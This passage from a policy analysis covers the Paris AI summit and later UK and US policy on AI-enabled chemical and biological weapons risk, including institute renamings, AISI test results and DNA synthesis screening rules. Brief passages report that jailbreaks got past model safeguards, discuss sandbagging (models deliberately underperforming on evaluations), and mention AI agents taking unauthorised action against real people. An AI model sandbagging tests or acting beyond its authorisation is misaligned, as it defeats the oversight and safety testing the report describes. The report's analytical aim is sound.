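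The statement also had defenders. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, written for the University of Oxford, called it a "welcome shift" away from the safety agenda, though they thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance. Reporters Without Borders, in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, welcomed the sentence on information integrity but regretted the lack of concrete measures. eTrade for all's commentary treats even the choice of "statement" over "declaration" as a deliberate and sensible reduction in ambition. These defenders gave reasons to include other subjects, but none argued that chemical and biological misuse had to be left out, and one sentence would have been enough to include it.

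Jessica Galissaire gave Euronews (2025) a more ordinary explanation. When so many countries draft a text together, she said, they look for the smallest common denominator and often end up with platitudes. This is plausible for a text with about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Park declaration, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the omission of chemical and biological weapons. Of the 28 countries that had agreed to the language on biotechnology in 2023, 22 signed in Paris, and long-standing treaties already commit most of the world to opposing these weapons. A sentence recalling those treaties should have been easier to agree on than one about market concentration.

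### Who signed

The official list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It appears in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) and in the English copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), which lacks the footnote on civil uses.

Sources give other totals for several reasons. The Élysée's first English release listed Estonia twice and left out Cambodia, which gives 57 countries, the figure that Tasioulas and his colleagues used. The release also listed 15 organisations, among them UNESCO, Sciences Po and Hugging Face. HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* gives 60 states, probably by counting the two unions as countries. Higher figures, such as the 61 countries reported by Climate Action and the 62 given by Bruun and colleagues, may reflect late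 signatures. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée had said these were possible. The safest figure is 58 because the Élysée named every country.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out that China signed the Paris statement after declining to sign in Seoul. There is no evidence that the drafters left out chemical and biological weapons to get China to sign, and China had accepted the wording on biotechnology in 2023.

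Six countries that signed at Bletchley Park did not sign the Paris statement: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom complained, among other things, that the text did not adequately address national security.

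## Britain's refusal and the renaming of its AI Safety Institute

Britain, which had started the series of summits, declined to sign in Paris, although its government said it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The spokesperson did not explain what those questions were or mention chemical or biological weapons. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, described London as less forthcoming about its reasons than Washington.

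The complaint about national security fits the text, which names no risk except the one to information integrity. The complaint about governance is vaguer and could apply to most non-binding declarations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with. That is partly because the government objected to omissions but never specified what the drafters should have added.

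Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cyber security, so the environmental language is unlikely to have deterred the government. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, however, welcomed the refusal partly because it doubted that the industry could reconcile environmental responsibility with its need for more energy.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, criticised the decision the same day. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. He was mainly worried about AI-generated misinformation, the one danger the signatories had promised to keep working on. His point about credibility is fair, since a country that asks others to sign declarations on AI safety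 weakens its case by refusing one. But signing would have meant endorsing a text with much less about severe risks than the one Britain had negotiated at Bletchley Park.

### A defence of Bletchley Park or alignment with Washington

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet largely accepted the government's explanation. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, they wrote that the refusal could be interpreted as "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy", since Britain was still funding AISI, as well as AI safety research through ARIA, a public funding agency. They thought Britain might use its safety expertise as a competitive advantage, and suggested it could form a bloc with the European Union on managing AI risks.

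This interpretation has two difficulties. If Britain had wanted to defend the Bletchley Park agenda, it could easily have said that the statement should have mentioned biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it did not. Britain had also accepted a leaders' declaration in Seoul, at a summit it co-hosted, that did not mention chemical or biological weapons. The two cases differ, because ministers in Seoul addressed these weapons in a separate text the next day and nobody did the same in Paris. Still, the omission alone had not stopped Britain from signing before.

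The other interpretation is that Britain followed the United States, which refused on the same day. Downing Street denied this. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", a spokesperson said. A government would probably say that whether or not it was true, so the circumstances are better evidence. President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with his administration while building closer ties with the EU. UKAI welcomed the refusal as a way of "retaining opportunities to work closely with our US partners". The Labour government had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not committed to a bill in its first parliamentary session. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that fear of losing investment, particularly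 from the United States, may have been one reason.

Britain and the United States complained about different things. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation", while the British spokesperson wanted more detail on governance and more on security. This suggests Britain was not just following the Americans, since it could have repeated their argument or kept quiet.

Both motives probably played a part. The complaint about national security was accurate and matched what the government did over the following days. But Britain had accepted texts with little substance before, and the American refusal made it much easier to reject this one, since Britain would not be alone and signing might have irritated an ally. Herbie Bradley, the former AISI employee who criticised the leaked draft, had proposed roughly this course before the summit.

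### The new name

On 14 February, three days after the summit closed, Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It kept the initials AISI.

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its first example was "how the technology can be used to develop chemical and biological weapons", followed by cyberattacks and by crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave the same examples in the same order in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee on science and technology. He did so again in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

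Within a fortnight of declining to say what the "harder questions" were, the government three times put chemical and biological weapons first on its list of AI risks. These weapons were therefore probably among the questions it had in mind in Paris. This does not prove that they were the reason for the refusal, since cyberattacks and crime are on the same list.

Kyle also told Onwurah that there had been "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and gave this as a reason to study the risks. By contrast, the French organisers had not publicly revisited the comparison with search engines that their AI commission had made in early 2024.

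The government said in its press release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. In the written statement he presented this as nothing new, saying the name reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

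"Always" is an overstatement, because the institute had included biased outputs from AI models in a February 2024 post on its approach to evaluations. The technical results it published that May did not cover bias. If bias had become a minor subject for the institute by 2025, the announcement changed little in practice, and it is unclear why ministers mentioned it. The new American administration was especially hostile to AI regulation concerning bias and free speech. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that the renaming may have reflected "a desire to align messaging with US allies", while the institute's basic objectives stayed the same. This explains the two exclusions more convincingly than it explains the emphasis on weapons, for which the government had its own reasons.

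### What changed at the institute

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start". Adam Beaumont, who became director later in 2025, gave a slightly different account in *Our 2025 year in review*, writing that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated" (Beaumont, 2025).

The only new team the government announced was a criminal misuse team, which had nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons. It would work with the Home Office on a range of crimes, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

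The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, is more directly relevant to weapons. According to the press release, the institute "will" work with Dstl, as if this were a new arrangement. In his letter, Kyle described the cooperation as already under way, with the institute's scientists working closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge and skills that serve legitimate research but could also help someone make a weapon. The institute had announced in May 2024 that it was working with government experts on the capabilities most relevant to national security. The renaming therefore seems to have publicised this partnership rather than created it.

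Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. This could be important for weapons risk, because the French AI commission's defence of open models depended on how capable they were, and their capabilities need continued testing.

The government announced no extra money in the press release. AISI grew out of a taskforce for which the previous government had announced £100 million in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that this was far more than the EU and the United States gave their equivalents. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, before the summit and the renaming, the government had reaffirmed its support for the institute's evaluations.

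The institute also gained no legal powers. It tests models before release with companies' consent, and in September 2025 it still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Measured by staff, money and law, Britain's commitment on chemical and biological misuse barely changed between the day before the summit and the day after the renaming.

### Chemical and biological testing before Paris

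AISI has evaluated AI models since November 2023. In May 2024, nine months before the Paris summit, it published its first technical post on the results. The post covered four areas, one of which was chemistry and biology.

For that exercise, AISI asked five language models from major developers more than 600 questions. Experts had written the questions privately so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. Some resembled questions a novice might ask when looking for information, and others resembled questions a specialist might ask to work faster. The models had to answer in their own words instead of picking from a list. People with doctorates or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with access to web search and up to an hour per question.

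Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The test measured knowledge, and the institute cautioned that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe". It was already running randomised trials to measure uplift, meaning how much access to a model improves what people can do.

The same tests showed that the developers' safeguards did little to prevent harmful answers at the time. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users try to get around this training with prompts called "jailbreaks". AISI used basic jailbreaks on four of the models, with five attempts at each harmful question. Each model answered almost all of the questions at least once.

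In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. AISI also published a method for judging longer scientific work, such as plans for experiments. Six days before the Paris summit opened, it published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Its staff held a session on risk thresholds during the week of the summit.

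None of this work can have moved from the summits to AISI, because AISI was already doing it. Britain had both a diplomatic and a technical channel for addressing chemical and biological weapons risk, and only the diplomatic one closed in Paris.

### What AISI has found since

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together results from two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. It contains the institute's main published findings on chemistry and biology.

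By then, AISI had built separate sets of biology and chemistry questions, with more than 280 in each. Experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the experts in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best of them answered roughly three in five biology questions correctly, a score about 60% higher than the experts'. Their performance in chemistry was some way behind but catching up.

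Knowing facts is only part of laboratory work, so AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It scored the protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacked an essential component, and then tried some in a laboratory. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024. When people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a difficult task, those with an AI model had nearly five times the odds of producing a workable one as those with only the internet. This directly addresses the search-engine comparison, at least for planning on paper.

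The best models also scored almost 90% higher than experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. In mid-2025, models overtook experts at doing this from photographs, which could be especially useful to a novice who can't describe the problem in technical terms. Models still struggled with some tasks, such as completing the whole design for a piece of engineered DNA, though they could find its components in online databases.

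The evidence is weaker on what people can then do in a laboratory. AISI reported that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more able or motivated people may also use the model more, so that pattern does not establish that using it more caused their success. The large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models is more rigorous, and it found no benefit on its main sequence of tasks. In activesite's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its organisers wrote that they had "some confidence there was not a large effect", although there were signs of a modest one on individual steps. They added that the results had surprised many experts, who expected more.

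These findings are compatible, because a model can answer questions better than a specialist and still not make up for a novice's lack of lab practice. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

Safeguards had become stronger, though unevenly. AISI compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse in the first system, and more than seven hours in the second. AISI still found such a jailbreak for every system it tested. Developers defended against biological misuse more heavily than most other categories, which suggests that they took the subject seriously regardless of what the summits did.

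Open models are a harder problem, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its training to refuse. One possible remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In August 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced a study of this approach with AISI and the research group EleutherAI. Stephen Casper of AISI, a co-author, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". AISI has since tried the same approach on open models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. On 26 October 2026, it reported that filtering was effective and selective there too, but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, or additional training by a user. This is a significant weakness, because a determined attacker could fine-tune the model.

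The institute published another biology study on the same day, about specialised AI tools for tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers limit who can use these tools, or publish only partial information about them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that this protection may not last, because a general-purpose AI agent might be able to reconstruct a tool from what its developer has published. To test this, AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave coding agents training data, fixed amounts of time and computing power, and limited information about a tool, but no internet access. They then measured how well the reconstructed tool performed. There was moderate evidence that some agents had memorised parts of the published tools, so their results may partly reflect recall. The paper on the study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, 2026),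 advises developers to be increasingly cautious about what they release.

Chemistry and biology take up a small share of what AISI publishes. Between January and October 2026, it published at least eight posts on AI models' cyber abilities before the two on biology. But publications are a poor measure of priorities in this field, because AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and its Chem-Bio team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. An outsider cannot tell from the blog how much chemical and biological work the institute does, or whether cyber security has overtaken weapons as a priority.

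### The new money of October 2026

In October 2026 the British government gave biological risk more public attention than at any time since the Bletchley Park summit. Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, warned in his annual threat update on 13 October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

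Eleven days later the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent non-profit organisation with autonomy similar to AISI's. Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency are part of the wider initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more. In *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) noted that the companies were contributing computing power, credits, access to models and technical support, not cash, and that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date.

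The lab will do a different job from AISI. It will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, which would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. It will not decide whether a company's model is too dangerous to release, and its remit does not include chemical weapons.

The lab is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for AISI. That is more than the institute's founding taskforce received, but the two sums have no stated time period, so they do not show how much the annual budget has grown. They do show that Britain did not lose interest after Paris. The government announced this money 20 months after the summit, when models were far more capable, so the decision is unlikely to be a delayed result of the refusal to sign.

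### Whether dropping "safety" helped

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the new name. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he argued that the word "safety" had tied a real problem to an imaginary one.

By MacCarthy's account, the problem began in 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed open letters about AI causing human extinction. Policymakers were embarrassed to endorse these fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they settled on "AI safety", a term flexible enough to cover extinction as well as more practical dangers, among which he counts non-experts making chemical or biological weapons. The British and American institutes worked on the practical dangers, but their names led many people to think of them as "hot-beds of concern about existential risk". If the public then stopped taking existential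 risk seriously, testing for weapons risks could lose support too. The word "security" removes that danger because it describes what the institute does.

MacCarthy did not read the British refusal as a defence of this work. He thought Britain and the United States should have signed the Paris statement, because signing would have confirmed that governments were setting existential risk aside. He also hoped AISI would not neglect bias, which he considers a real risk that testing institutes need to assess.

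Some evidence supports his argument. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that Kara Frederick, who later became an assistant to President Trump, said the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". An institute that wanted to keep working with American officials had good reason to avoid the term. The Paris summit also fits his account in one respect, since the public quarrel there was mostly about loss of control.

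But France is a poor example of weapons risk losing prominence because of its association with existential risk. The French AI commission had assessed the two separately, so a different word would not have changed its finding on weapons.

The British government did not fully accept the separation either. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited the scientific report by Bengio's group and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI kept loss of control among its research priorities. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research into keeping AI systems under control, had raised £27 million with its partners.

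Loss of control and weapons risk are also hard to separate. AISI has studied "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Models can do this when instructed to, although by December 2025 AISI had not found one doing it unprompted. If a model did, tests might miss its chemical or biological abilities, and its developer could release it without the right safeguards. An institute that stopped studying loss of control because it considered it science fiction would therefore have less reason to trust its own results on weapons.

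In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This also made it harder to call loss of control far-fetched, as MacCarthy had in February 2025.

Another drawback of the word "security" is that governments tend to keep security matters to themselves. AISI shares its findings with allies and companies. This is sensible when the details could help an attacker, but it leaves out most of the countries that were in Paris. AISI was already cautious about publishing before 2025, so the new name did not create this problem, but it does not help solve it either.

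## The American refusal and later US policy on AI and biological weapons

The US government's AI Safety Institute, like its British counterpart, tested AI models for dangerous abilities, but the United States sent none of its technical staff to Paris. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), which cited three unnamed sources, the Trump administration cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including institute representatives. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

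The institute's staff had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their British colleagues only months earlier, so the delegation lacked the American officials with the most recent experience of such tests. Their absence does not show that the administration doubted the risk from weapons, since it had been in office for less than three weeks and also kept Homeland Security officials at home.

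### What Vance said about security

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on 11 February. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Roll Call's full transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows four main points: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers.

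He did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, terrorism or pandemics. The security threats he described all came from foreign governments. He said hostile states had "weaponized AI software" to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He also said that some had stolen AI and used it to improve their military intelligence, and that others sold cheap, subsidised equipment abroad to get inside other countries' information networks. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

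That last promise is broad enough to cover a model that helps design a pathogen. But Vance was talking about rival states acquiring AI, whereas ministers in Seoul had worried about private groups using it to make weapons. Export controls on chips do little to stop someone who already has access to an American chatbot.

Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but served liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and then compared AI to the sabre. Concern about misuse rests on the same idea, but Vance used it to argue that holding back would be the greater mistake. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

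He also said that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The French AI commission had a similar worry about market concentration. The concern is fair for licensing or costly paperwork, but it applies less to testing by a government institute, which can do much of the work itself.

### Why the United States did not sign

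Vance did not mention the leaders' statement in his speech, so his reasons for rejecting it must partly be inferred. A source close to the organisers told the news site PYMNTS that they had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. That resistance explains the general American attitude better than it explains this decision, because the statement is non-binding and contains almost no regulation.

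Some of the statement's wording fits Vance's complaints more closely. In his commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions widespread speculation that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. The only risk the signatories named was to information integrity, and Vance criticised European rules on "so-called misinformation" as a way of keeping adults from opinions that a government dislikes. The statement didn't mention the weapons risks that Washington later included in its own policy documents.

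According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The signed text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. If the United States did make these demands, France rejected two of the three, which would have been a sufficient reason for the United States not to sign.

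The third item, existential risk, is missing from the text, but this is weak evidence of American influence because the French organisers also had little wish to discuss it. The leaked draft that Transformer published already omitted the earlier summits' commitments on severe risks, and European officials had seen a version of the text six days before Trump took office. Vance's speech offers only slight support. He complained about countries that drive reliable power off their grids, which fits an objection to the environmental language, but he did not discuss existential risk or the UN.

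The account is a plausible explanation of the refusal, though it depends on a single newspaper report. It does not explain why the statement omits chemical and biological weapons, which were not on the reported list.

The British objection differed from the American one in that Britain had asked for more on security and governance. A British government source also told PYMNTS that Britain had been unable to amend specific language. Neither government publicly cited the omission of chemical and biological weapons as its reason for refusing.

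### From safety institute to CAISI

The American institute's staff soon faced possible dismissal. On 20 February 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of the about 3,400 employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the institute. The plan was to dismiss people still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

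Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had also announced her departure shortly before the summit. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the cuts would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI while saving a trivial amount of money.

These reports described dismissals that were still only planned. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a light-touch approach based on standards. On 3 June 2025 he announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST.

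Lutnick complained in the announcement that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also instructs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The administration set these priorities less than four months after Vance had passed over chemical and biological weapons in Paris.

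The word "demonstrable" gives the centre a reason to test whether a model can help with a pathogen or a nerve agent, and an excuse to spend less time on dangers that nobody has yet observed. MacCarthy had recommended much the same division when he welcomed the British institute's new name.

CAISI also negotiates voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of their models. It works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies because so much knowledge about weapons is secret. It compares American AI with that of rival countries, looks for backdoors in foreign systems, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation it considers burdensome.

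Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". A month later, Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* that the government was turning away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition.

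Carvao is right about the tasks concerning foreign rivals and foreign regulation, which have little to do with safety. But MacKenzie's interpretation fits the announcement better on chemical and biological weapons, because testing for those risks remained one of the tasks.

However, Lutnick announced no budget, staff numbers or legal powers for CAISI, and a developer can refuse to let it test a model for biological risk. The announcement describes what CAISI was supposed to do, but does not show how many chemical or biological tests it has carried out since or their results.

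### Biosecurity in the AI Action Plan

In Paris, Vance had promised an AI action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, is mostly about winning a race with other countries, but it has a separate section headed "Invest in Biosecurity". Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security went through the relevant provisions one by one. According to Hopkins (2025), in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the section contains three measures:

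- Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and the government would enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' own assurances.
- OSTP would bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.
- CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions would develop and update tests of AI models for national security risks.

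In another section, the White House put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for such risks, in partnership with their developers. It also asked agencies, including NIST and CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. Five months earlier, the administration had reportedly been preparing to dismiss much of the institute's staff.

Hopkins approved of most of this, since her centre had recommended several of the measures, but she saw a gap in the data-sharing system, which is meant to catch customers who split an order among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. She thought this would require an independently run database, and that Congress would probably have to pay for it, since a White House plan cannot give agencies new money.

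She also worried that CAISI might take on too much. AI companies already run dozens of expensive biological tests, and she advised the centre to concentrate on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. For the same reason, she wanted it to examine specialised biological models as well as chatbots. In her view, a language model mainly increases the number of people who could make a known weapon, while some specialised models could also make the worst possible weapon more harmful.

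Hopkins gave Evo 2, then the largest model of its kind, as an example of a specialised model. It is smaller than the leading language models, but its biological training data could give it more worrying abilities. Hopkins thought CAISI should offer to test a very small number of such models. CAISI would need biologists for this, but she noted that the plan's worker training measures focused on electricians and heating and cooling technicians.

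The White House also encouraged developers in the plan to release open models. This makes the biosecurity measures harder to carry out, because safeguards on open models are easy to remove. Testing before release could identify a dangerous open model, but CAISI has no power to stop its publication. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on controls on physical materials, especially synthetic DNA.

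### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA online from companies that manufacture the sequence they send. Some instead make DNA on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. Screening means comparing each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Someone who gets a complete plan for a biological weapon from an AI model still needs materials, so screening can help whether or not the model's safeguards work.

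According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010, long before anyone proposed an AI summit, and revised it in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the detailed rules on 29 April 2024, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

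Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, three months after the Paris summit, he signed a new order, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. OSTP missed the early August 2025 deadline by 15 months.

In June 2026 Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to OSTP that it was still unclear after more than 400 days whether a new framework existed, and asked for a reply by 17 July (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In July the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, also could not determine whether OSTP had completed the work, according to Legis1 (2026).

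Screening had political support despite the delay. Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter urging the White House to make it mandatory, according to a briefing on proposed legislation by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The White House also included screening in its memo on research priorities for the 2027 budget, according to the same briefing.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a screening law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says that leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, even though their companies, unlike the AI companies, would have to do the screening.

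The White House finally issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, found it considerably stricter than the framework it replaced.

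| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group |
| Proof of screening | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST verifies the screening systems and tests them with simulated attacks |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
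| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report them directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

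The main gap is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Suppliers that also serve customers covered by the rules may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market and to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law. A law would also be harder for a future president to revoke than an executive order like Biden's, which Trump revoked.

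*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, summarised further reservations from experts interviewed by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but said that an attacker might get around the minimum length by ordering many short pieces from different suppliers. The White House had promised in the AI Action Plan to address a similar problem through data sharing. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that someone could modify a pathogen without ordering new DNA.

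Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only within the United States. Before the policy came out, however, Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. The United States could then influence other countries without negotiating a summit text. The rules would not reach suppliers that have no American customers, or those that sell only to customers the federal rules don't cover.

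The policy will take effect in stages, reaching full force in October 2027. Before then, NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screening systems and test suppliers. The White House made these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and that the funding was uncertain.

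### Trump's proposal on the Biological Weapons Convention

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify that countries comply. The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organisation that inspects factories and stockpiles.

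Verification is difficult in biology because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Trump did not explain in the speech how the AI system he proposed would distinguish between the two, and he announced no budget or timetable.

The speech also addressed a different problem from the one at the earlier AI summits. Trump proposed using AI to catch governments that break a treaty, much as French officials had suggested that AI could help identify unknown ways of making chemical weapons. Neither idea would stop a private person from misusing a model. But the speech is evidence against the view that the administration refused to discuss biological weapons with other countries. Trump chose to raise the subject at the UN, although seven months earlier, if the Times account is correct, Washington had wanted the UN kept out of the Paris statement.

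### Whether the concern survived the rejection of "safety"

Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted soon after the summit that the United States would accept a narrow agenda on security more easily than a broad one on safety. In his RUSI commentary, he wrote that the narrow agenda would involve only the most advanced models and would not require the wide-ranging regulation that Vance opposed. Later US policy largely matched his prediction. The administration removed "safety" from the institute's name, kept biosecurity and chemical weapons in its remit, and gave biosecurity a section of the AI Action Plan. It issued two more executive actions on AI in 2026, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the resulting approach as voluntary, focused on security and intended to speed up adoption.

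Not all of the biological policy came from concern about AI, however. Trump's order of May 2025 also dealt with gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious. Many people fear that a laboratory accident during such work could start a pandemic, and the argument over the origins of COVID-19 made it a political issue. As Reason (2025) notes, the Obama administration paused some of these experiments in 2014, long before chatbots were a concern. Trump might well have issued the May order even if there had been no AI summit.

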